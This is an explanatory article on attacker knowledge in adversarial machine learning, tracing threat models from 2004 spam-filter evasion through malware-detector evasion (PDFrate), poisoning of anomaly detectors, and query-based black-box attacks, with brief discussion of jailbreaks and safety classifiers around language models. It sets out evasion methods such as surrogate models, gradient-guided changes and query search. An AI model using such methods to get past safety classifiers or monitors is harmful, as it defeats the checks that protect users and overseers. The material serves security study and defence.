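# How much an attacker knows: from perfect knowledge to black-box access, in spam filters and in language models

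## What does it mean to say how much an attacker knows?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date its first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter. The field now also covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its results depend on assumptions about how much the attacker knows about the target, the model or deployed system they want to defeat. A spammer with a copy of the filter can work out which words will get a message through before sending anything, while one without a copy has to guess, or send messages and see which arrive. Between 2004 and 2014, several research groups built this difference into formal schemes, and researchers still usually sort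 attacks on a scale from perfect knowledge to none.

### A spam filter

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a few classes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) analyses one example in detail, SpamBayes, an email filter with public source code. SpamBayes splits a message into tokens, which are mostly words. It uses a collection of sorted mail to calculate a score for each token, roughly the probability that a message containing that token is spam. To judge a new message, it combines the scores of the message's tokens, treating them as independent, and compares the result with two thresholds. It then labels the message spam, ham (legitimate mail) or unsure.

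A classifier's features are the properties of an input that it takes into account. In SpamBayes, each feature is the presence or absence of one token. The parameters are the numbers that training sets, here the token scores. If every possible message is a point in a space, the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes from one class to another. A spammer has to get a message from the spam side of this boundary to the other side while still advertising something. Biggio and Roli describe the two traditional ways of doing this: misspelling words that indicate spam, or adding words that are common in legitimate mail.

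A much smaller filter is enough to show what knowledge is worth. Suppose that it has only six features and computes

score = 3·prize + 2·free + 1·invoice + 0·weather − 1·thanks − 2·meeting

where each word counts as 1 if it occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The filter blocks every message that scores 3 or more. A spammer wants to send "free prize", which scores 5, and can add any of the other four words but cannot drop the two that do the selling. Adding "meeting" brings the score down to 3, which is still too high. Adding "meeting" and "thanks" brings it down to 2, and the message goes through.

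### A language model

A language model also works on tokens, in this case words or fragments of words. Given some text, though, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities, called logprobs, along with the reply. A language model's parameters, usually called weights, commonly number in the billions.

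*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes how such a model is made. Pre-training on very large amounts of internet text teaches the model to predict the next token. In the process it acquires many abilities, including some that its developer would rather not offer to the public. The developer then trains it on examples of good replies, and after that with rewards for the kind of reply that people prefer. The model also learns to refuse certain requests during this later training. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and no separate rule in the code determines what it may answer. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content that its developer tried to prevent through training or other safeguards.

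A separate model called a safety classifier often guards the language model by checking inputs or outputs and blocking those it classifies as harmful. Its job is similar to a spam filter's. Many products also put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's input. The target of an attack on a chatbot is therefore often a system with several parts, and an attacker may know one part thoroughly and another hardly at all.

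What an attacker can learn and do also depends heavily on how the developer makes the model available. An API-served model runs on its provider's machines, and users can only send it requests through a programming interface (the API). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own hardware, inspect it and change it, and they need not run any safety classifier beside it.

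### Goal, capability and knowledge

A threat model states the conditions under which a defence should hold. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since a sufficiently powerful attacker can defeat any defence. They divide assumptions about the attacker into goals, capabilities and knowledge.

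The goal is what the attacker wants to achieve. A spammer usually wants the filter to make one kind of error, letting spam into the inbox. Huang and colleagues also studied an attacker who makes the filter block so much honest mail that its owner switches it off. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add the goal of misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on what the system will produce, as jailbreaks do.

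Capability is what the attacker can alter. As Huang and colleagues point out, the sender of an email has complete control over its text but little over its route or time of arrival. Research on images usually limits the attacker to small changes, written as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, D a measure of the distance between them and ε the largest distance allowed. Such a limit makes little sense for malware, where the constraint is that the altered program must still do its damage. Similarly, an attacker altering a message to get past the toy filter must keep both selling words.

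Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the target before and during the attack. It can vary while the attacker's goal and capabilities stay fixed. For example, two spammers may want the same message delivered and be able to add the same four words to it, but only one has seen the filter's weights.

The border between capability and knowledge is not fully settled, because queries can fall on either side. A query is one input sent to the target, together with the response observed. Vassilev and colleagues list access to queries among the attacker's capabilities. Carlini and colleagues place queries under knowledge, and distinguish degrees of black-box access by the number of queries and the kind of output returned. Both placements are reasonable, since permission to send a query is something the attacker can do, and the response is something the attacker then knows. An attacker who starts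 with only a connection to the target may know a good deal about it after a thousand queries, so describing only what the attacker knows at the start leaves out much of what matters.

### From white-box to black-box

In a white-box attack, or attack with perfect knowledge, the attacker knows everything about the target, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. The gradient of a score is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input feature changes. For the toy filter, it is the list of weights: 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The spammer picks the words with the most negative weights, "meeting" and "thanks", and uses them to write a message that gets through on the first attempt. In a neural network, the gradient differs from input to input, and computing it exactly requires the parameters because it means working backwards through all the layers. With text, words can't be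 added in fractions, so the attacker can use the gradient to choose which substitutions to try but still has to test them.

A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the target and observe the feedback. How much the attacker can learn depends heavily on how detailed that feedback is. Suppose first that the toy filter returns its score with every message. The spammer sends "free prize" and gets 5, then sends it four more times, each time with one of the other words added. The scores are 6 with "invoice", 5 with "weather", 4 with "thanks" and 3 with "meeting". If the spammer correctly assumes that the filter adds up the words' weights, these five queries reveal the weights of all four added words, and the sixth message gets through.

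Now suppose the filter returns a single bit, blocked or not blocked. All four messages with one added word come back blocked, so the spammer cannot tell the helpful words from the useless ones. Adding all four words at once also fails, because "invoice" pushes the score back up to 3. Trying the words in pairs will succeed, but the spammer may need ten messages in all. That is manageable with six words, but trying combinations blindly is impractical with a vocabulary of many thousands, so the attacker needs a better method or better information.

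An attacker can get better information by building a surrogate, a model that the attacker fully controls and attacks in place of the target. The spammer collects mail from a similar source, trains a filter on it, and reads that filter's weights instead. If the surrogate also marks "meeting" and "thanks" as signs of honest mail, a message that gets past it will get past the target too. An attack that is made on one model and also succeeds on another is said to transfer. Transfer can fail if the surrogate learns different weights from the target. A surrogate trained on a sailing club's mail might give "weather" a strongly negative weight and "thanks" none, and the spammer would then send "free prize meeting weather", which the target scores at 3 and blocks.

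Anything between white-box and black-box access is called grey-box, or limited knowledge. The term is vague unless we specify which parts the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli list four, θ = (D, X, f, w): the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. (This D is unrelated to the distance above.) A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only a substitute or an estimate, so perfect knowledge is written without hats. In the typical grey-box case, (D̂, X, f, ŵ), the attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects similar data and estimates the parameters by training a surrogate model.

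Biggio and Roli call the black-box case "zero knowledge", but by their own account this is an exaggeration. They put a hat on all four items and leave none blank, because an attacker who knew nothing could not begin. Anyone who attacks a malware detector knows that it looks for malware, and can guess what kinds of programs it was trained on. The attacker must also have some idea of what the detector examines. If it judges programs by watching them run, inserting code that never runs will change nothing, however many queries the attacker makes.

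### The design and the key

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military ciphers that gave cryptography an answer to how much a defender should assume an attacker knows. Petitcolas writes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that its designers should consider everything else public, including the algorithm. Enemies capture machines and bribe clerks, and a design that thousands of people use will eventually leak. A key is short and arbitrary, so its owners can choose another after a leak.

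Machine learning researchers adopted Kerckhoffs's principle. Huang and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and often something about the training data. Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to rely on keeping the defence algorithm secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. The white-box setting has since become the most common one for robustness tests, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) justifies it partly by the principle and partly because full knowledge permits the strongest attacks. Huang and colleagues also warn against assuming that the attacker knows too much. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can reconstruct the classifier exactly, but a defender who plans only for such an attacker may be planning for an unrealistic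 threat.

A learned model has no obvious equivalent of a cipher's key. Its architecture and training method correspond roughly to the cipher's published algorithm, which leaves the weights as a poor candidate for the secret. According to Carlini and colleagues, the defender must be able to easily replace any secret on which a defence depends, and an attacker must not be able to extract any information about it by querying the system.

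Replacing a language model's weights requires another training run, and the new weights can't differ from the old ones as freely as a new key can differ from an old key. In the toy filter, for example, any weights that filter spam must count "prize" against a message and "meeting" in its favour, so a spammer's old trick has a fair chance of working on the new version.

Extraction is possible because every answer a model gives depends on its weights and so carries some information about them. An attacker learned four of the toy filter's six weights in five queries. Large models are far harder to extract. Vassilev and colleagues cite work which found that an exact copy is impossible to extract and that even a copy with equivalent behaviour is computationally prohibitive. But an attacker may need only partial information. The spammer who received one bit per query got past the filter without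 learning any of its weights, whereas someone without the key to a good cipher cannot read the message at all.

Some researchers have tried to give models the secret key they lack. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), for instance, describes an image classifier that uses such a key to scramble each picture before classifying it. Changing the key still requires retraining the model. The weights of open-weight models are public from the day of release, so any remaining protection has to work against an attacker who has them.

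### One scale or several

The usual labels fit language models badly when it comes to training data. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box knowledge to include the training data, and give knowledge of a model and its parameters without the data as an example of grey-box knowledge. Developers who release weights often don't release their training data, so many attacks on open-weight models are grey-box by that definition. Yet the same taxonomy elsewhere says that open-weight models readily give attackers white-box access. That fits the definition in Carlini and colleagues, which requires only complete knowledge of the model and its parameters.

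Other researchers describe an attacker's knowledge item by item. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal or withhold, instead of redefining the terms again: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data and the randomness used at test time. If the weights are secret, the list also covers whether the attacker may send queries and what kind of output they return. *SoK* (2024), a study of how to describe an adversary's knowledge, is more formal. It represents each source of information as an oracle, an abstract device that takes a query and returns a string of bits, and defines ways to compare and combine oracles.

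If an attacker's knowledge is a list of separate items, it may be impossible to say which of two attackers knows more. Suppose a company builds a chatbot on an open-weight model and puts its own safety classifier in front. One attacker has the weights but has never tried the chatbot. Another has never seen the weights but has spent a month querying the chatbot and knows fairly well what the classifier lets through. A single scale can't capture this difference. An attacker of a spam filter in 2004 had one classifier to defeat, and knowing more about it made the attack easier. For language models, it is unclear whether one scale from perfect knowledge to none still describes the attackers, or whether each item on the list needs its own measure.

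## What could an attacker know in the frameworks of 2004 to 2014?

The earliest work assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, in which each player knew all of the other's costs and rewards. The spammer also knew the filter itself, including every probability it had learned from its training mail. Over the next ten years, researchers studied attackers who lacked parts of this knowledge, and by 2014 they could measure how much some of those parts helped an attacker against a detector in public use.

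### A spammer who knows the whole filter

The filter in this game was a naive Bayes classifier, which works much like the toy filter above. Each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, contributes to the score

log( P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate mail) )

which is negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. The spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the filter's threshold. When changes differ in both cost and effect, this is as hard as packing a knapsack optimally, but Dalvi and colleagues found an algorithm that comes as close to the best answer as the spammer likes. If the spammer can only add words, and every word costs the same, the answer is simple: add the most innocent word, then the next most innocent, until the message passes.

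The experiments credited the spammer with 20 units for each spam message delivered and deducted 1 for each word added, so adding more than 20 words to a message was not worthwhile. The mail came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of them before the attack and all 481 after it. A spammer with the same knowledge who could only replace words with synonyms got 408 through.

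Dalvi and colleagues conceded that players are unlikely to know this much about each other in practice, but defended the assumption as standard in game theory and thought each side could usually make a rough guess. The assumption also helped the defender, who could use the spammer's costs, and the expectation that the spammer would play optimally, to work out which innocent-looking messages were probably spam in disguise. The resulting filter missed only 93 of the messages with added words and blocked no legitimate mail. In practice, the defender would have to guess the spammer's costs and the spammer would have to guess the filter's weights.

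The same paper also contains an early attack without perfect knowledge. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, the filter kept changing, so the spammer trained a new naive Bayes classifier on the current filter's outputs and planned the next attack against that copy. The copy was a surrogate, though the paper doesn't use that term, and it performed about as well as the filter it imitated. Neither side won, and the filter's results swung back and forth between two values. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they began to look innocent again.

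A year later, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that attackers rarely have perfect knowledge and must learn about a classifier from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. In their model, the attacker does not know the weights but can send messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They measured the difficulty of an attack by the number of queries it needs. They still assumed that the attacker knows the features, which they admitted was an idealisation.

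### A taxonomy with no axis for knowledge

Researchers at Berkeley meanwhile tried to put attacks on learning systems in order. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), proposed a taxonomy, which the group later applied to SpamBayes in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010). The version that Huang and colleagues published in 2011 has three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the data from which the classifier learns. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and works on the finished classifier, for instance by probing it.
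- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the classifier. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. A privacy attack extracts confidential information, and Huang and colleagues added this category to the original two.
- **Specificity.** The attacker may care about one particular message or about any message of a broad class, with a continuous range in between.

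None of these axes measures what the attacker knows. A spammer carries out an exploratory integrity attack whether he has read the filter's weights or is guessing. Huang and colleagues include knowledge in the game they use to formalise the taxonomy. The defender first chooses a learning algorithm, H. The attacker, who may know H, then chooses one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for altering the inputs that the classifier will later receive. The algorithm learns a classifier, f, only after the attacker has chosen, and f is then applied to the test data.

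Huang and colleagues go on to ask how much an attacker can know about the algorithm, the features and the data. Even if the attacker knows the algorithm, a designer could keep some random element of it secret, such as the starting state for training. But Huang and colleagues knew of no strong security guarantee from doing this, and many starting states may lead to the same classifier. A designer might also keep the features secret, but many tasks have standard ones, such as single words for sorting documents, and an attacker may be able to approximate specially chosen features with simpler ones.

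The data is the most plausible thing to keep secret, since organisations often protect their users' data separately. But a spammer can add to a filter's training data by sending it mail, an insider can look at the rest, and anyone can find out roughly how often people use particular words in email.

### What partial knowledge of the data is worth

The attacks on SpamBayes show that an attacker's aim can depend on knowledge of the data. The spammer sends messages full of ordinary words, and when the filter trains on them as spam, it learns to treat those words as signs of spam. An attacker who knows only the victim's language can make the filter unusable by sending a whole dictionary. One who knows which words are common in email can use a shorter list that works at least as well. An attacker who knows part of a particular message, such as a competitor's offer, can make the filter block that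 message. Huang and colleagues simulated this last attack by giving the attacker a 50% chance of guessing each word of the message.

Huang and colleagues also compared three grades of knowledge in attacks on a detector that monitored the links of Abilene, a backbone network, for unusual traffic. The detector learned the pattern of normal traffic using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most, and raised an alarm when traffic departed too far from that pattern. The attacker planned to flood one route through the network in a denial-of-service attack. While the detector was still learning, the attacker sent varying amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, along that route so that large swings there would look normal.

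An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and adds chaff at random. A locally informed attacker has compromised one entry point to the network and sees how much traffic passes through it. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Nobody could know this, but Huang and colleagues included the case to find the limits of the method. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the denial-of-service attacks. When the locally informed attacker added enough chaff to raise the average traffic on the links by 10%, the detector missed 28%.

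That is a large increase over what an attacker who sees one entry point achieves, although the detector still caught nearly three attacks in four. The locally informed attacker could also raise the share of missed attacks considerably within a few weeks by increasing the chaff by 5% or 15% each week while the detector retrained on the previous week's traffic. Knowledge is hard to separate from capability here, because the attacker sees the local traffic only by controlling the place where it enters. Huang and colleagues introduce the three grades as differences in capability and later discuss them under knowledge.

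### Knowledge as something to vary in a test

Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli developed these ideas into a general procedure for testing classifiers. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) summarises the procedure and lists five things that an attacker may know fully, partly or not at all. The first four, which later made up θ, are the training data, features, learning algorithm and parameters. The fifth is feedback that the attacker gets by using the deployed classifier, such as the labels it gives to the attacker's samples.

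Whoever tests the classifier states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and writes the attack as an optimisation problem. They then run it, and repeat the test with more or less knowledge if necessary. For an attacker who wants to get a malicious sample x₀ past a detector, the problem is to find

x* = arg min ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where g is the detector's score, d measures how much the attacker has changed the sample, and d_max is the largest change allowed. An attacker who knows the parameters minimises the true score g. One who does not has to minimise an estimate, ĝ, taken from a surrogate. The goal and the permitted changes stay the same, so any difference in success comes from the difference in knowledge.

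Testing a classifier against an attacker with perfect knowledge shows how badly it could do in the worst case. Biggio and colleagues warn that assuming the attacker knows very little means relying on secrecy, so researchers often assume that the attacker knows at least the features and the algorithm. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) also gave their attacker the training data. They called this generally unrealistic but defended it as a worst case, and suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

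### Attacking a copy of a malware detector

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) measured how much an attacker loses by not knowing the parameters. The targets were detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Each keyword marks an embedded object such as a page, a comment or a script. Removing an object can break a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts, by at most 50 in total.

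The researchers used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half for training and half for testing, and averaged their results over five random splits. They attacked small neural networks and two kinds of support vector machine, one with a flat boundary and one with a curved boundary. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They set every detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files.

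The attacker with perfect knowledge knew the features, the algorithm and the parameters, but did not have the training data. This attacker followed the gradient of the target's own score. The attacker with limited knowledge knew the features and the type of classifier, but not the parameters. This attacker took 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the target, used the target to label them, trained a surrogate on those labels, and followed the surrogate's gradient.

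With perfect knowledge, the attacker almost always got past the linear support vector machine by adding 5 to 10 keywords. These were usually the same keyword repeated, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. With limited knowledge, the attacks succeeded only slightly less often. For the linear detector, a likely reason is that the surrogate only had to pick out the same few words to add, as with the toy filter.

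The attacks worked about as well when the researchers trained the surrogate on the files' true labels instead of the target's labels, because the targets classified almost all of the files correctly. An attacker who already knew which files were malicious could therefore have skipped the queries.

Perfect knowledge was also not always enough. The neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but mainly because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, where the gradient gives hardly any indication of which way to go. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the attacker's objective, which rewards similarity to known harmless files:

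F(x) = ĝ(x) − λ · (estimated density of harmless files at x)

where λ sets the weight of the new term. This made the neural networks much easier to evade, both for attackers who knew the parameters and for those who did not. Against the linear detector it made the attack less effective, because it led the attacker along a less direct path. So an attacker who already had every parameter could still gain from a sample of ordinary files.

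The limited-knowledge attacker had a considerable advantage because the 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training data. Someone attacking a real service would have to find their own files, which might be quite different.

### PDFrate

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) tried this on PDFrate, a working online service that accepted any PDF. PDFrate used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data, and returned the percentage of trees that classified the file as malicious.

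Its designers had described 135 of its 202 features and the algorithm's settings, and one of its training sets was available for download. Šrndić and Laskov could therefore simulate attackers with different amounts of knowledge by choosing which of this information to use. They named each scenario by what the attacker knew well, using F for the features, T for the training data and C for the classifier's type and settings. Of the eight possible combinations, they tested the four that include F.

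In all four cases, the attacker could read the 135 published features and change 68 of them, though 33 of those could only be increased. The attacker made these changes by adding content to a part of the file that PDFrate examined but PDF readers skipped, so the malicious code still worked. An attacker without the training data used about 10,000 other files, with malicious ones from the virus-scanning site VirusTotal and harmless ones from web searches. An attacker who did not know the classifier's type used a support vector machine as a substitute.

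Šrndić and Laskov used two attacks. In the mimicry attack, the attacker gives a malicious file the feature values of a harmless one, as far as possible, does this with 30 different harmless files, and submits only the version that does best on the attacker's own local classifier. The other attack was the gradient method of Biggio and colleagues, with its extra term for similarity to harmless files. This method requires a score that changes smoothly, but a random forest's score changes in jumps, so Šrndić and Laskov could use it only in the scenarios where the attacker trained a support vector machine as a surrogate.

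They started with 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate scored at 100%. These files came from PDFrate's own training data, which made them harder to disguise. The median scores after the attacks were:

| Scenario | Known besides the features | Attack | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | nothing more | mimicry | 42% |
| F | nothing more | gradient | 34% |
| FC | classifier | mimicry | 37% |
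| FT | training data | gradient | 29% |
| FTC | training data and classifier | mimicry | 28% |

Mimicry in scenario FT also gave a median between 28% and 42%. If PDFrate's users had treated every file that scored above 50% as malicious, at least three quarters of the files would have got through in every case except mimicry in scenario F.

When the attacker already knew the classifier, also knowing the training data lowered the median by 5 percentage points in the gradient attack and by 9 in the mimicry attack. Knowing the classifier but not the training data lowered it by 5. Switching from mimicry to the gradient method helped about as much as another piece of information, lowering the median by 8 points for an attacker who knew only the features.

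The surrogate in scenario F was a poor copy of PDFrate. It classified 99.5% of the attacker's own files correctly but only 61% of the files in PDFrate's training set. It also classified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as harmless before the attacker had changed them. The attacker still lowered PDFrate's median score to 34% by following the surrogate's gradient.

Having the real training data did help the attacker predict whether the attack would work. In scenario FC, the attacker's local random forest gave the disguised files a median score of 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. With the real training data, the local median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%. An accurate prediction matters to an attacker who wants to submit a file only once, because a service may notice repeated attempts.

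PDFrate's designers had considered a different attacker, who knows the six most important features and their usual values in harmless files. In their tests, setting those features to harmless-looking values badly reduced the detector's accuracy. Šrndić and Laskov got a similar result with the ten most important features when they changed the feature values directly, but the attack was ineffective when they applied it to real files. They could set only five of the ten, and changing one feature often changed others. For example, a longer author name also makes the file larger and shifts the relative position of everything in it.

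The designers had also proposed a defence: including examples of the expected attack in the training data. This worked against the expected attack, but the detector's accuracy fell below 10% against a different one. As in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the defence depended on how well the defender knew the attacker.

### Which knowledge mattered most

Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowing the features helped an attacker most, followed by knowing the training data. They considered knowledge of the training data and the exact type of algorithm helpful but not crucial, because an attacker can approximate both. In the experiment by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker likewise lost little by having to estimate the parameters. The evidence for ranking training data above the type of classifier is weaker, because it rests on differences of a few points on a single detector.

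Šrndić and Laskov showed how far an attacker can get by knowing some of the features and little else, but they did not test an attacker who knew none. Dalvi and colleagues, Lowd and Meek, and Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the features, and Huang and colleagues studied systems whose features were public. Šrndić and Laskov attribute the importance of features to how designers choose them. Experts pick properties that are easy to compute and tend to occur in malicious files but do not make them malicious, and an attacker can find and change the same properties. An attacker who did not know the features would have to infer them from the detector's output or measure how its score changes when a file is changed, and in 2014 Šrndić and Laskov knew of no technique for either.

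## How many queries does it take to get past a classifier?

A spammer could get past any filter by deleting the advertisement and sending a polite note instead, so a count of queries means little until we say what the spammer wants to end up with. Lowd and Meek dealt with this by giving the attacker a cost function, a(x), which states how much worse each possible message x is than the one the attacker would most like to send. In the version they studied most closely, the cost is

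a(x) = a₁·|x₁ − b₁| + a₂·|x₂ − b₂| + … + aₙ·|xₙ − bₙ|

where b is the ideal message, the x's and b's are the values of the n features, and each a is the price of changing one feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would cost a lot, and adding a harmless word very little. If every price is 1 and the features are words, the cost is just the number of words added or removed.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter lets through. An attacker who could read the filter's weights would look for a message with that cost. Lowd and Meek's attacker can only make membership queries, which return a label but no score. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through.

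Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers learnable within a factor k if some method always finds a passing message that costs at most k times the minimum, using a polynomial number of queries. With n features, a polynomial number grows like n² or n³, for example, rather than doubling with each new feature, as 2ⁿ does. For 100 features, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The number of queries may also depend on how many digits are needed to write down the classifier and the two starting messages. The term "learnable" is slightly misleading because the attacker doesn't have to learn the whole classifier.

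Such an attacker has almost no chance against some classifiers. Suppose a filter allows exactly two messages, and the spammer starts with the one that suits them less. The filter blocks everything else, so the spammer can find the better message only by luck or by trying exponentially many messages. Linear filters, which work like the toy filter, are much easier to get past.

### Features that can take any value

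Lowd and Meek first assumed that each feature could take any value, as a measurement might. The attacker starts with a blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match those of an allowed message, until the classifier lets it through. The messages just before and just after the label changes differ in a single feature, so the attacker learns that this feature affects the label and whether raising it makes a message look more or less like spam. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness. Finding one takes at most n queries, where n is the number of features.

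The attacker then adjusts this feature, repeatedly halving the search interval, until the message is almost exactly on the boundary, and steps back by one unit. From there, the attacker changes each of the other features in turn until the label flips again. If a feature has to change by 4 units to match the effect of 1 unit of the first feature, its weight is a quarter as large. This procedure, called a line search, needs few queries because each halving doubles the precision.

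Once the attacker has estimated all the weights, they return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. This is the lowest-cost way to get past the classifier, because changing any other feature would shift the score less for the same cost. One more line search finds how far the feature has to move. The resulting message has a cost of at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The attacker can make ε as small as they like, and a smaller ε adds only a few queries.

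### Words that are either present or absent

A spammer can't keep changing a word's value in this way, because the filter checks only whether the word is present. The spammer has to combine several words, and so can't measure each word's weight separately.

Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word ever affects the label is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly t. The numbers become the word weights of a filter that blocks any message with a total above t, and one more word gets a weight between 0 and 1. This word can tip a message over the threshold only if the other words add up to exactly t, so anyone who could always tell whether the word matters could also solve subset sum. The problem would be just as hard for an attacker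 who knew every weight.

A spammer can find a good disguise without knowing how many queries it takes. Lowd and Meek's method starts from a message that passes the filter and reduces the number of changes that separate it from the original spam, either by undoing one change or by replacing two with one. It stops when neither step leaves a message that still passes.

A filter with five useful words shows how this goes. Suppose that the spammer's message scores 8 and the filter blocks anything that scores 3 or more. Adding "agenda" or "minutes" lowers the score by 3, and adding "regards", "Tuesday" or "attached" lowers it by 2. The spammer knows none of these numbers, only that the message gets through with all five words added. The spammer now tries taking words out:

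1. Without "agenda", the message scores −1 and passes, so "agenda" stays out.
2. Without "minutes" as well, it scores 2 and passes, so "minutes" stays out too.
3. Taking out "regards" next gives 4, and the filter blocks the message. The same happens with "Tuesday" and with "attached", so the spammer puts each of them back.

After five queries, three added words remain. The spammer then tries replacing two of the three with one of the discarded words. All six ways of doing this give a score of 3, which is still too high, so the spammer stops after eleven queries with three added words.

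The best answer is two words, "agenda" and "minutes", which bring the score down to 2. By now the spammer has tried nine of the ten possible pairs, all except this one. Trying the tenth would be easy with five words, but a list of 23,000 words contains about 264 million pairs. Luck also matters, because if the spammer had started by taking out the three weaker words, the same method would have found the best answer and checked it in eight queries.

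Lowd and Meek proved that the method never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would have to lower the spam score more than the two weakest changes in the spammer's message combined. The spammer could then have replaced those two with that one and still passed the filter, so the spammer would not have stopped. The proof assumes that all changes count equally.

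### The Hotmail experiment

To see how many queries this takes on a realistic filter, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy model, which also adds up word weights but sets them differently. Both used almost 290,000 features and blocked 10% of legitimate mail.

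The simulated spammer did not know all of these features. In one version of the experiment, the spammer could add or remove any of 23,000 English words from a spelling dictionary. In the other two, the list was cut to 1,000 words, either the most common ones or a random selection. Lowd and Meek ran each combination of filter and list 1,000 times, using a version of the method that skipped tests which could no longer help. The figures for cost and queries are:

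| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 words | naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 words | maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common | naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common | maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random | naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
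| 1,000 random | maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than necessary, and the worst changed 50% more, which is better than the method's guarantee of at most 100% more. But disguising one advertisement took 261,000 test emails, and a spammer who sent that many would probably be noticed, although the words that disguise one advertisement should help disguise the next.

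The shorter lists cut the number of queries by a factor of ten or more, but the spammer had to add a few more words to the message. The common words did no better than the random ones. The choice of filter made a larger difference. The maximum entropy model had more words with large weights, so the spammer needed only a few changes to get past it and had fewer to test.

These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a sign witness, which made up 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against the maximum entropy model. These runs failed because the experiment allowed changes only to the body of the email, and other features had already determined the label. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could usually get around this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. They had also designed the method to be easy to analyse,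 and expected that an attacker who knew something about email could succeed with far fewer queries.

### Curved boundaries

Many detectors don't have a flat boundary. An anomaly detector may draw a sphere around normal traffic and raise an alarm for anything outside it. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to such detectors. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is true of a ball but not of a ring. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it blocks or the inputs it allows form a convex set, and in a linear classifier both sets are convex.

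They called the attacker's task near-optimal evasion, which means finding an input that gets past the classifier at a cost of at most 1 + ε times the minimum. As before, features could take any value, and the cost was a weighted sum of the changes to them.

Suppose the blocked inputs form the convex set. The inputs that cost at most C make up a diamond around the ideal message. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature. The attacker queries the corners. If the detector blocks them all, it also blocks everything inside the diamond, because the blocked set is convex, so the minimum cost is above C. If one corner gets through, the attacker has a passing input that costs C. Either result narrows the range that can contain the minimum, and the attacker next tries a cost within that range.

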